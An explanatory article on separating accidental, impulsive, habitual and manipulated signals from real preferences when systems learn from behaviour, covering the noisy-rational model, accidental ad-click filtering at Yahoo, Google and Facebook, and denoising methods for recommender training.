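# Telling accidental from intended signals when learning preferences from behaviour

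## What an action can say about a preference

Many computer systems learn what people want from what people do. A recommender system, which picks the videos, products or posts a person sees next, learns from clicks, viewing time and purchases. Developers train chatbots partly on the answers that people pick or mark with a thumbs-up, and some robots revise their aims when someone pushes the robot's arm aside. A signal is a recorded act that a system uses as evidence of what a person wants. Signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but people also do things they did not mean to do, or meant only for a moment, and the record usually looks the same either way.

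A shopping site's log might record a click as a user number, a product number, a time, a position on the screen, and the word "click", which is not enough to tell why the user clicked. They may have wanted to look at the product, or tapped it while aiming for something else. The picture may have caught their eye, and a minute later they wished they had not looked. They may open whatever is at the top of that page every morning. The caption may have been written to annoy people into clicking, or a group of sellers may have agreed to click on the product to push it up the rankings.

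### Feedback, choice and preference

Engineers sort signals by how they collect them. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the person gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a survey answer, while implicit feedback comes from ordinary use. Decker (2025) explains in *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* that ratings are clear but scarce, because most users do not take the extra step of giving them. Clicks and purchases are abundant but hard to interpret: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a missing click may mean only that the user never saw the item. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out that researchers also tend to count implicit feedback as approval, whereas a rating can be good or bad. Users who know that a feed learns from their behaviour now act deliberately to steer it, so an action that the system records as implicit feedback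 may be intended as a signal.

Inferring a preference from an action relies on an old idea in economics called revealed preference, which assumes that what a person chooses shows what the person prefers. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, if someone chooses X from a set that also contains Y, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. Economists can test a record of choices for consistency by checking whether someone who picks X when Y is available ever picks Y when X is available. This test exposes contradictions, but a person who presses the same wrong button every time would pass it.

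According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists broadly agreed before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s that preferences were complete, consistent, independent of context and revealed in choice. Experiments then showed that preferences were systematically inconsistent and dependent on context. Recommender research still relies on much of the older view. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) criticises standard ranking methods for assuming that a small set of clicks reveals a person's true order of preference.

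Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They grant that the two often coincide, as when a child who prefers chocolate ice cream picks it over vanilla. Credit card fees are harder to interpret. New account holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time a customer pays a fee, the likelihood of paying it again the next month drops by a third. This decline makes it much more likely that new customers were making mistakes and learning from them than that they valued being able to pay late, as their early payments would imply if taken as revealed preferences.

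The alternative is to ask people what they want. Economists have long distrusted these stated preferences, since people can say anything without consequence. Beshears and colleagues would still use them as evidence, though not at face value. In the figures they cite, 70% of American smokers say that they want to quit, and a theory of what smokers want ought to account for that as well as for their smoking. More recent evidence suggests that asking can help a good deal. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared forecasts of film ratings on the site MovieLens. A member's own guess about a particular film predicted that member's later rating better than all the machine signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals cut the forecast error by a quarter. The comparison probably favours the guess somewhat, because the same person supplied both the guess and the rating. Most of the prompts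 also went unanswered, which is the usual reason systems rely on behaviour instead.

### Four kinds of misleading signal

A slip, a term from the psychology of error, is an act the person did not mean to perform. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981), which examined roughly 1,000 incidents, does not count choosing a bad goal or reasoning badly towards a good one as a slip. In one of Norman's examples, a driver heading for the fish shop takes a road that is almost the same as the road home, misses the turning, and arrives home without fish. Tapping an advertisement when reaching for the close button is a similar error.

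An impulse action is one the person intends at the time but does not endorse on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips and might still be hoping that the host will move the bowl. Which of the guest's two attitudes should count as the real preference is disputed. Impulses may well be over-represented in large logs. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that high-volume behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional responses, so algorithms learn more from what people react to than from what they think over.

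A choice is habitual when a person repeats it because they made it before, or because it is the default, without comparing the options. Someone who opens the same news site every morning means to open it, but the click is only weak evidence that they prefer it to other sites. Habit can also cause slips, as it did when the driver followed the familiar route instead of the plan and ended up without fish.

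Manipulated engagement covers actions that the system pressures users into, such as replying to an infuriating post, and actions by outsiders who want to shape what the system learns, such as a coordinated rating campaign. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses such campaigns mathematically. In its model, a group of users gives high ratings to items whose true value to them is zero. If the platform measures its success by total reported ratings, the false ratings raise it, so the platform has no reason of its own to object.

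Of these four, only the slip is strictly unintended. The guest meant to take the next chip, the reader meant to open the usual site, and the angry user meant what they wrote. Their acts are sound evidence of what they intended but poor evidence of a lasting wish. A larger button or a request to confirm can prevent many slips, but an angry user will still confirm. All four kinds can leave a false positive in the log, meaning an act recorded as approval of something the person did not like or want.

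### The noisy-rational model

Few researchers assume that people always choose what is best for them. The usual compromise is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how it can cover many sorts of behaviour. If $U(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, the probability of choosing it is

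$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,U(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,U(b))}$$

or, more briefly, $P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\,U(a))$, where the sum runs over all the options. The parameter $\beta$ (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose that there are two options and one is better by a single unit of value. With $\beta = 0$ the person in effect tosses a coin. With $\beta = 1$ the better option wins about 73% of the time, with $\beta = 3$ about 95%, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person never errs.

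To learn a preference, the system uses the formula in reverse. It computes how probable the observed choices would have been under each candidate $U$, then shifts its belief towards the candidates that make them likely. The options need not appear on a screen. A person who switches a robot off can be read as preferring stopping to whatever the robot was about to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that an unstated set of options is risky, because the designer may get it wrong. With a mistaken tap, for example, the system records a choice among products when the user was choosing between staying on the page and leaving it.

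Everything short of the best choice counts as noise in this model, and the noise has a particular shape. How likely an error is depends only on how much worse the wrong option is, so near-ties produce many errors and costly blunders are rare. The formula has no term for where the close button sits, for what the person did yesterday, or for who wrote the caption. It follows that, for any $\beta$ above zero,

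$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,\bigl(U(a) - U(b)\bigr)$$

which means that whatever people choose more often must be worth more to them. If slips gather on one item, the only place the model can put them is in that item's value.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors tend to cancel out when averaged. With a hundred times as much data, the typical error in an average shrinks to a tenth. Beshears and colleagues point out that if each person's choice equals the best choice plus noise that averages about zero, the average choice reveals what is typically best, even though individuals often get it wrong. Systematic errors push choices in the same direction, so averaging over more people only measures the bias more precisely. Their example is workers who put retirement savings into their own employer's shares. Workers on average wrongly report that these shares are less risky than a diversified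 fund, so a larger sample of workers would not bring the average closer to the right answer.

Slips are mostly not random. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, describes "error traps", situations that keep producing the same error in different people. British studies of trains that passed stop signals found that a very large proportion of the incidents happened at relatively few signals, which suggested badly placed or hard-to-see signals more than careless drivers. A screen layout can also lead different people to make the same error.

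An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. A site shows two items 1,000 times each. Item A gets intended clicks on 2% of showings and accidental clicks on 0.2%. Item B gets intended clicks on only 1%, but because it sits beside a close button, it gets accidental clicks on another 2%.

| Per 1,000 showings | Wanted clicks | Slips | Clicks in the log | Slips as a share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
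| Item A | 20 | 2 | 22 | 9% |
| Item B, beside the close button | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| Item B, with A's slip rate | 10 | 2 | 12 | 17% |

Ranking by clicks puts B first, although people want A twice as often and two thirds of B's clicks are mistakes. If both items had the same slip rate, A would still rank first, by 22 clicks to 12 at a rate of 0.2% and by 40 to 30 at 2%. The slips would not average to zero, because a stray tap can only add a click. But each item would get the same number of them, so A would stay ahead by 10 clicks, though its lead would shrink in proportion. The ranking reverses when B's slip rate exceeds A's by more than one percentage point, which is A's true lead.

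More data makes the problem worse here. With 1,000 showings each, A would still match or beat B by chance in about one log out of seven. With 100,000 showings each, that would almost never happen, and an analyst would report with great confidence that users prefer B.

A better value of $\beta$ can partly rescue the inference. Many studies leave $\beta$ at 1, but in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested fitting it to the person instead. They gave people a known goal, estimated $\beta$ from how well their behaviour served it, and used that estimate when learning an unknown goal. The fitted value worked better than the default, and it helped even where the errors were systematic. Overestimating $\beta$ did far more damage than underestimating it, because a high value makes each mistake count as strong evidence. The known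 goal matters because choices alone do not determine $\beta$, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. The survey also describes a variant in which people follow the model 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. This variant allows only for slips that fall evenly on every option, which is the kind that left A in front.

A single number for how noisy a person's choices are helps much less when their errors are systematic. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a short-sighted person who sees only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. Across their simulations, assuming the wrong kind of error hurt the inference far more than the person's particular kind of irrationality did.

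*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case of this with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the scores then train the language model. Horter and colleagues built comparisons in which an answer showing a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, was preferred to the correct answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training and less than 2% of the time after training with a fixed $\beta$. None of the fixed values they tried, from 0.1 to 1, made much difference. When they instead set $\beta$ separately for each comparison, lowering it wherever another language model judged that the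 preferred answer looked biased, the trained model answered correctly 67.6% of the time.

The labels were simulated, and real annotators may not err so uniformly, but the result fits the algebra. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the evidence from every choice but never reverses it, so a biased majority remains a majority. This may also explain why fitting $\beta$ helped Ghosal and colleagues, if the biases in their tests weakened the evidence more often than they reversed it. The improvement in the later experiment came from information outside the choices, the judge's opinion of each answer. For the kinds of bias that the judge could barely recognise, accuracy improved by at most one percentage point.

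### How the log feeds itself

A learned objective describes past behaviour and also determines what people see next. Suppose the site acts on its ranking and gives B 90% of the next 2,000 showings. The change looks like a success because total clicks rise from 52 to about 58, but wanted clicks fall from 30 to 22, and the share of clicks that are mistakes rises from 42% to 62%. The next round of training starts from this log, in which B has many more clicks than before and A has only 200 showings, too few to provide much evidence against the ranking. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that the standard measures for recommender systems treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Testing the system on fresh clicks would therefore not expose the problem, because those clicks contain the same kinds of mistakes.

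This can happen even when a company means well. The host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example refills the bowl out of kindness, sees the guest eat those chips too, and has still more reason to refill it. Their formal model also assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a set of design guidelines, warns that implicit feedback tends to reinforce what people already do, and recommends combining several signals because intent is hard to discern from any one of them. It also tells designers to expect the feedback to change when the interface does. If the site moved the close button away from B, and B's slip rate fell to A's, B's clicks would drop from 30 to 12 per 1,000 showings even though users' preferences had not changed.

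## Mistaken taps on mobile advertisements

Many online advertisers pay an ad network for each click. The network places the ads in apps and sites owned by other companies, called publishers, and gives them a share of each payment. When someone taps an ad by mistake, the advertiser pays for a visitor who did not want to come. The network also trains a model on past clicks to choose future ads, so the mistaken tap counts as evidence that people like the ad.

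Researchers at Yahoo tried two ways to correct for accidental taps in click data, both on the company's own ad network, Gemini. They judged intent by dwell time, the time between tapping an ad and returning to the app. The first method deleted the clicks with the shortest dwell times from the training data, but this made the model predict too few clicks. The second method kept the total weight of the accidental taps without assigning it to the specific ads that received them.

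### Sorting clicks without labels

In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) assumed that nobody can build a set of correctly labelled accidental clicks to train a detector on. They considered using conversions instead, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. But many advertisers do not share their conversion data, and those that do are not typical. A click without a conversion can also be deliberate, since people look at products they do not buy.

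The network can measure dwell time itself. On 40 ads, visits that ended in a conversion typically lasted about 308 seconds, and other visits about 26. Long stays are therefore associated with commercial value, but this does not show that very short stays result from accidental taps. To identify accidental taps, Tolomei and colleagues used the distribution of dwell times. They conjectured that there are three kinds of click: accidental clicks, where the user reaches the advertiser's page and immediately goes back; short clicks, where the user meant to tap but the page disappoints; and long clicks, where the user stays. When they plotted the logarithm of dwell time for one ad, they saw several peaks, including a small one at around 1.8 seconds.

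To separate the humps, they fitted a mixture, which treats the observed dwell times as a blend of simpler distributions:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, f_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i = 1$$

Here $x$ is the dwell time, $w_i$ is the share of clicks that belong to curve $i$, and each $f_i$ is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Logarithms spread out the short times, where the difference between two and three seconds matters far more than the difference between 100 and 101.

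No click comes with a note of which curve produced it, so the researchers used expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two estimates. It starts from a guess at the curves and computes, for each click, the probability that it came from curve $i$:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{w_i\, f_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\, f_j(x)}$$

It then re-estimates each curve's share, mean and variance from all the clicks, weighting each click by $r_i(x)$. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving. The result may be only a local optimum, so analysts often repeat the procedure from different starting guesses.

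Adding a curve never makes the best fit worse, so fit alone can't determine how many curves to use. Tolomei and colleagues used two standard scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which they give as $-2\ln L + 2K$ and $-2\ln L + K\ln n$, where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture and $n$ is the number of observations. They chose the number of curves with the lowest score, up to a maximum of three. Their two one-month samples each contained about 10,000 ads and 6.5 million clicks. On their reference app, three curves scored best for 82.5% of the ads in one sample and 65.4% in the other.

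This gives only limited support for three kinds of click, because three was the maximum allowed and the comparison could not have selected four. The formulas as printed also penalise each extra curve, whereas the usual versions penalise each extra parameter, and a curve adds three of those (a share, a mean and a variance). If the researchers computed the scores as printed, the penalty for a third curve was too small.

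For every ad with three curves, Tolomei and colleagues took the median of the fastest curve, $e^{\mu_1}$, and then the median of those medians across ads. This gave a threshold of 2.1 to 2.2 seconds. A larger sample of 120,000 ads and 70 million clicks, with a separate threshold for each app, gave a median threshold of 2.1 seconds, with about 2.4 on Android phones and 1.8 on iPhones. Half of the clicks under any curve take longer than its median, so even if the fastest curve contains only accidental clicks, the cut-off misses about half of them. They describe their choice as the conservative one.

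The gap between Android and iPhone suggests that dwell time depends partly on the device. It includes the time the page takes to start loading and the time the user takes to find the way back, neither of which has much to do with intent. The cut-off can also count deliberate taps as accidental. Someone who wants the product may still leave within two seconds if the page is broken or obviously wrong for a phone. Gemini sold native ads, which imitate the look of the content around them, so a reader could also tap one on purpose, thinking it was an article, which is a mistake about the ad but not a slip in Norman's sense.

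The share of accidental clicks held steady across the two samples but changed in a different period, after a redesign of one app. The researchers call this anecdotal, but it favours interpreting the clicks as slips, because one would expect such a change if the layout causes the taps.

### Charging for slips

Tolomei and colleagues first applied the thresholds to advertisers' bills. In their view, refunding every accidental click would have cost the network and the publishers too much, so they proposed a discount instead:

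$$\text{price of an accidental click} = \text{normal price} \times \frac{N_{\text{app}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

$N$ is the share of an app's clicks that are not accidental, and the reference app is the one with the highest share. In one example, an accidental click on a one-dollar ad would cost the advertiser 75 cents. Discounting accidental clicks instead of refunding them in full reduced the loss of revenue by about 73%, so advertisers would still have paid nearly three quarters of the price for clicks that the network had classified as mistakes.

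The researchers kept the share of accidental clicks confidential, but their discount factors imply a minimum. Since $N_{\text{ref}}$ cannot exceed 1, $N_{\text{app}}$ cannot exceed the discount factor. The simplest version of the estimate gave factors of 0.72 and 0.64 for two apps in the same sample, so at least 28% of clicks on the first and 36% on the second fell below the threshold. If those clicks were accidental, a click model trained on these apps was learning to predict many mistaken taps along with real interest in the ads.

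### Deleting slips from the training data

The click model predicts the probability that a user will click on each available ad. The network multiplies that probability by the advertiser's price per click to get the ad's expected revenue, then shows the ad with the highest expected revenue. Tolomei and colleagues trained one version of the model on all clicks and another on only those above each app's threshold, then compared the two on about 1.8% of live ad traffic. The version trained on filtered clicks raised the click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, by 3.9%, and revenue per thousand showings by 0.2%. Both differences were statistically significant.

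If clicks rose by 3.9% and revenue by only 0.2%, revenue per click must have fallen by about 3.6%. The filtered model had apparently shifted towards ads that people tapped more often but that brought in less revenue per click.

Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, and Yahoo's ad business became part of Verizon Media. Kaplan, Krasne and colleagues (2021) returned to the problem in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, and report that the company did not incorporate the 2018 method in its click model. Filtering had not shown a lasting revenue gain, even with a correction added to the predictions. A gain of 0.2% in one test on a small share of traffic may not have held up. Tolomei and colleagues write, however, that Yahoo did put the per-app version of the thresholds into production.

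Kaplan and colleagues attribute the failure to under-prediction. Suppose the network shows an ad 1,000 times and gets 10 intended clicks and 2 slips. The next 1,000 users will presumably slip about as often, so the right forecast is 12 clicks, or 1.2%. If both slips are deleted from the training data, the model sees 10 clicks in 998 showings and predicts 1.0%, about a sixth too low. Live users keep slipping, so the model under-predicts as soon as it goes into service, and it loses auctions it should win because it undervalues its ads.

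Deletion also changes which ad wins, even when slips are equally common on all of them. In another invented case, two ads compete for a place where 2 in every 1,000 showings lead to a slip:

| Per 1,000 showings | Price per click | Intended clicks | Value with slips deleted | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper ad | $1.00 | 10 | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Dearer ad | $1.80 | 5 | $9.00 | $12.60 |

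Deleting accidental taps makes the cheaper ad win, so the network gets more clicks at a lower price but earns 60 cents less. The 2018 test showed the same pattern, with clicks rising much more than revenue, although other changes in the mix of ads could also have caused it. The extra revenue from the more expensive ad comes entirely from charging more for accidental taps. A network that wants to rank ads by intended clicks has reason to prefer the filtered model's choice.

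### How much a slip says about the ad

Deleting accidental clicks makes sense if they carry no information about the ad, and Kaplan and colleagues offer evidence that they carry little. Accidental clicks made up 6.37% of clicks on smartphones and 4.77% on tablets, and the share fell from 6.37% to 1.58% as users' familiarity with the site increased. Small screens and unfamiliar pages make accidental clicks more likely whatever the ad is for, although people new to a site may also be more likely to mistake a native ad for an article.

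They also compared two campaigns in the same position on the same site. Overall click rates differed by 45.5%, but accidental click rates differed by only 6.1%. Whatever made one campaign more attractive had almost no effect on how often people tapped and left at once.

The comparison gives a rough estimate of how many fast exits followed deliberate taps on ads with bad pages. If many did, fast exits should have risen with the number of deliberate clicks. If the two campaigns' pages put people off equally often, and slips were equally common, a 6.1% difference in fast exits means that only about an eighth of fast exits (6.1 divided by 45.5) could have followed deliberate taps. But this estimate comes from one pair of campaigns, and it would be too low if the less popular ad led to a worse page.

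These shares are far below the 28% and 36% implied by the earlier discounts. The apps were different, and layout strongly affects how often people tap by mistake. Missing data may also contribute to the gap, because Kaplan and colleagues had dwell times for only 13% of clicks and counted all the others as intended.

### Spreading the weight of slips

Kaplan and colleagues moved the slips' weight onto the showings that nobody clicked on, instead of deleting the slips. Ordinarily, each showing is labelled 1 if it was clicked and 0 if not. In the example with 12 clicks, their method relabels the two slips as non-clicks, which makes 990 non-clicks. Each non-click then gets a label of $2/990$, or about 0.002, so the labels still add up to 12.

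| Training data | Sum of labels | Showings | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Slips deleted | 10 | 998 | 1.0% |
| Slips spread over non-clicks | 10 + 2 | 1,000 | 1.2% |

A model can learn from fractional labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For a label $y$ and a predicted probability $p$, this is

$$-\bigl[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

For a group of ad showings with the same model inputs, the total loss is lowest when the prediction $p$ equals the average label, here 12 in 1,000. Kaplan and colleagues prove that their relabelling preserves calibration, meaning that predicted and recorded clicks agree on average.

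So far the outcome is the same as training on all the clicks, but the method helps when there are several ads. For example, suppose two ads in the same position are each shown 1,000 times. One gets 10 intended clicks and, by chance, all four accidental ones, while the other gets 12 intended clicks and no accidental ones. Counting every click puts the less popular ad ahead by 14 to 12. Spreading the four accidental clicks evenly over both ads' non-clicks adds about two to each ad's intended clicks, which puts the more popular ad ahead by about 14 to 12.

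The real system spreads the weight unevenly. A second model estimates how likely each showing was to produce an accidental tap, and showings with higher estimates get more of the weight. This ties accidental taps to the circumstances in which the ad was shown, so the click model is less likely to attribute them to the ad.

In the earlier invented example, item B appears beside the close button, and relabelling keeps its total at 30 clicks, 20 of them slips. If other ads also appear beside that button, the model can learn that any ad there gets about 20 extra clicks. But if only B ever appears there, the model can't use the totals to separate B's appeal from the effect of the button's position.

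### Testing the 2021 method

In an 11-day live test with 1% of traffic for each version, the version with relabelled slips earned 1.18% more revenue than the existing model, which ignored the difference between slips and other clicks. The gain was about six times the one reported in 2018. This is fairly good evidence that relabelling increases ad revenue, at least on this network.

It is less clear how well the threshold detects intent. Kaplan and colleagues tried a range of values and chose three seconds because it gave the click model the best offline results. The offline test used desktop traffic for which they had no dwell times. Three seconds may or may not be the point that separates accidental taps from deliberate visits, and it is higher than the threshold that Tolomei and colleagues had fitted.

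If slips were as common among the clicks without dwell times as among the rest, the method found only about one slip in eight. The true share is probably higher, because dwell time is recorded only when the user returns, and people who tap by mistake nearly always do. Methods that drop the clicks a model fits worst during training avoid this gap, since they don't need dwell times.

Higher revenue is also an ambiguous sign of success, because the click model may have become better either at matching ads to people's interests or at predicting mistaken taps that the network gets paid for. In the two-price example, an accurate model picks the more expensive ad, even though half as many people want it, because each mistaken tap on it brings in $1.80. The same predictions could serve users better if the network subtracted the expected mistaken taps before ranking the ads, but it would then give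 up the 60 cents.

Yahoo did not run the system for much longer. In February 2023, the company announced that it would close Gemini and have the ad company Taboola sell its native ads instead (Axios, *Yahoo to lay off more than 20% of staff*, 2023).

### What other ad networks do

Facebook adopted a two-second cut-off for ads that it placed in other companies' apps. Its *Updates to Clicks and Impression Reporting* (2017) states that people who spent less time than that on the advertiser's page had "almost always" clicked by accident, and that the company would stop counting such clicks. Advertisers would not pay for them and publishers would get no credit, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Is Expelling Unintentional Clicks From Its Garden*. A Facebook product marketing manager told AdExchanger that sales and app downloads "very, very rarely" followed such short visits. This is good evidence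 that the clicks were worthless to advertisers, but a deliberate tap is also worthless to them if the page fails to load, and that tap is still some evidence of what the user wanted.

Google's *Preventing accidental clicks for a better mobile ads experience* (2016) describes how the company's ad network ignores taps that come too soon after an ad appears. It notes that a professional baseball player has roughly 680 milliseconds to react to a fast pitch, which is too little time to read and consider an ad. The network also ignores taps at an ad's edge, where the user was probably aiming for something else. Both signs occur before the landing page loads, so a bad page cannot affect them. When Google extended these protections to native ads, the share of clicks that led to conversions rose by more than 10% on average. Some rise was likely, because removing any group of clicks that rarely lead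 to a sale raises the conversion rate of the rest.

When Google's systems detect that an ad placement is producing unintended clicks, they add a button, such as "Visit site", that the user must press after tapping the ad. According to Google's *About Confirmed Click*, this can apply to a whole site, an app or a single ad position, and the button goes away after a sustained improvement. The second tap is close to explicit feedback on whether the first was intended. The extra step may lose a few people who were only mildly curious, although Google says that those who meant to click typically continue.

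Like the 2021 method, this approach attributes slips mainly to ad placement. Google's list of causes includes ads close to navigation buttons and pages that shift while loading, moving an ad to where the user was about to tap. Since October 2025, publishers have been able to see where the extra step applies to their ads, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdSense Adds Confirmed Click Status Breakdown To Reports* (2025). They can then move those ads to prevent slips rather than correct for them afterwards.

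More recently, Google has used language models to examine app and page content, ad placement and user interactions. Bjorke (2025), in *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*, credits better content review with a 40% reduction in invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad placement, based on Google's internal data. Google's *About invalid traffic* includes bots and fraud in this category as well as accidental clicks, so the 40% figure does not measure accidental clicks alone.

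People evidently still click on ads by accident. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) describes Mike Ryan's analysis of more than 550 million clicks on shopping ads from the last quarter of 2025. Nearly one in five clicks on the Google Display Network, which places ads on other companies' sites and apps, was invalid. Most of these did not appear fraudulent, and Ryan assumes that most of the non-fraudulent ones were accidents. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Google keeps its detection methods secret to stop fraudsters from evading them and does not tell advertisers which clicks it rejected.

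## Clicks and purchases that users later rate badly

Someone who buys a book online usually means to buy it. But the buyer has only seen a cover, a description and some reviews, and may dislike the book after reading it. If so, a system that counts the purchase as approval has logged a false positive. Some buyers later rate what they bought, which lets researchers compare the purchase with the rating.

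Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, made this comparison on three public datasets.

| Dataset | Recorded act | Counted as a false positive | Number of acts | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-book | Buying a book | Rating below 3 out of 5 | 2.71 million | 7% |
| Yelp | Using a restaurant or bar | Rating below 3 out of 5 | 1.67 million | 16% |
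| Adressa | Opening a news article | Leaving within 10 seconds | 0.42 million | 59% |

The Adressa dataset has no ratings, so its figure depends on a dwell-time threshold, as do the ad networks' figures for accidental taps. Ratings are better evidence of dissatisfaction, but a one-star review may be about a late delivery rather than the product, and the Amazon and Yelp data leave out everyone who never wrote a review.

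### Training with and without the false positives

Wang and colleagues trained a neural-network recommender called NeuMF twice, once on every recorded interaction and once with the false positives removed. They tested both versions only on held-out interactions that users did not later dislike, so recommending a book the buyer came to hate would not count as a success. They measured recall@20, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the model's top 20 recommendations, and NDCG@20, which also gives more credit for items nearer the top.

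On Amazon-book, NeuMF's recall was 0.0293 with clean training, which leaves out the false positives, and 0.0265 with ordinary training, a drop of 9.6%. NDCG fell by 8.8%. On Adressa, recall fell by 23.7% and NDCG by 11.8%. Clean training gave better results even though it used less data (less than half as much on Adressa), so including the false positives was worse than removing them.

The Adressa result is less stable than the Amazon one. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, reports a better score for ordinary training on Adressa, which reduces the drops to 21.8% and 3.9%.

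### Adaptive denoising training

Most logs contain too few ratings to clean the data this way. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of false positives during training. If the model gives a recorded purchase the probability $\hat y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln \hat y$, which is large when $\hat y$ is small. Early in training, false positives had clearly higher losses than other interactions. By the end, the two groups had similar losses because the model had memorised both. Wang and colleagues suggest that false positives are harder to predict because the items people dislike resemble the items they never choose.

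Their method, adaptive denoising training, comes in two versions. The truncated loss ignores purchases whose loss exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{truncated}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } -\ln \hat y > \tau(T) \\ -\ln \hat y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold changes with the training step $T$, so that the share of examples dropped follows a schedule:

$$\epsilon(T) = \min(\alpha T,\ \epsilon_{\max})$$

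The drop rate $\epsilon$ starts at zero, because an untrained model's losses are a poor guide to which purchases are odd. It then rises linearly, at a pace set by $\alpha$, to the cap $\epsilon_{\max}$. Caps between 0.1 and 0.3 worked well, and accuracy fell sharply above 0.4. Each training batch pairs every purchase with a randomly chosen item that the user did not buy. The algorithm drops only purchases, but it calculates how many to drop from the size of the whole batch, so a rate of 0.2 removes 40% of the purchases.

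The reweighted loss keeps every purchase but gives surprising ones less weight:

$$L_{\text{reweighted}} = \hat y^{\,\beta} \times (-\ln \hat y)$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, and a larger $\beta$ penalises surprising purchases more. Values from 0.15 to 0.3 worked best.

In this invented batch of four purchases, the truncated loss drops one purchase in four, and the reweighted loss uses $\beta = 0.2$. The model does not receive the ratings.

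| Purchase | Later rating | $\hat y$ | Ordinary loss | Truncated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular crime novel | 5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Another crime novel | 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Bestselling diet book | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.17 |
| Guide to lichens | 5 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 1.45 |

Truncation and reweighting both penalise the lichen guide most, even though its buyer loved it. Truncation drops the lichen guide and keeps the diet book, which its buyer hated. Reweighting takes 37% off the loss for the lichen guide and only 28% off the loss for the diet book.

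### Unusual tastes that look like mistakes

Few people buy guides to lichens, so a model has little data to predict who will want one. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026) prove in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* that if purchases of rare items tend to have higher losses, any method that gives less weight to high losses shifts the training data towards popular items. Suppose popular items make up 80% of purchases and rare ones 20%, a ratio of four to one. If denoising leaves popular purchases with an average weight of 0.9 and rare ones with 0.6, the effective ratio becomes 0.72 to 0.12, or six to one.

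The proof assumes that rare items have higher losses, but the evidence for this is limited. In one early snapshot of training on Yelp, well-rated visits to less popular businesses had higher losses than the false positives. Across three datasets and three models, denoising often reduced the number of different items recommended across all users. This measures the effect on rare items. Zeng and colleagues did not measure the effect on people with unusual tastes, though it is probably similar.

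Wang and colleagues' own check also shows that the truncated loss discards many good purchases. On Amazon-book it removed nearly half of the false positives (purchases that the buyer rated badly), but only about 10% of the purchases it removed were false positives. These figures imply that it discarded roughly a third of all purchases. The researchers put its precision at about twice that of random discarding, but 7% of the purchases in the dataset are false positives, so random discarding would have a precision of about 7%.

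They acknowledge the problem in the 2021 version and argue that hard examples in noisy data probably do more harm than good in training. They also grouped users by their number of recorded actions, and accuracy improved in every group. But someone with few purchases may buy only bestsellers, so this doesn't show whether accuracy improved for people with unusual taste.

### How much the method helped

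The 2021 version gives these average improvements over ordinary training, across all three datasets:

| Model | Truncated loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GMF, a form of matrix factorisation | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| NeuMF | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| CDAE, which already trains on deliberately corrupted data | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from Amazon-book and Yelp. In the 2020 version, the truncated loss raised NeuMF's recall@3 on Adressa by 29%, from 0.1094 to 0.1416, but ordinary training scored 0.1416 in the 2021 version.

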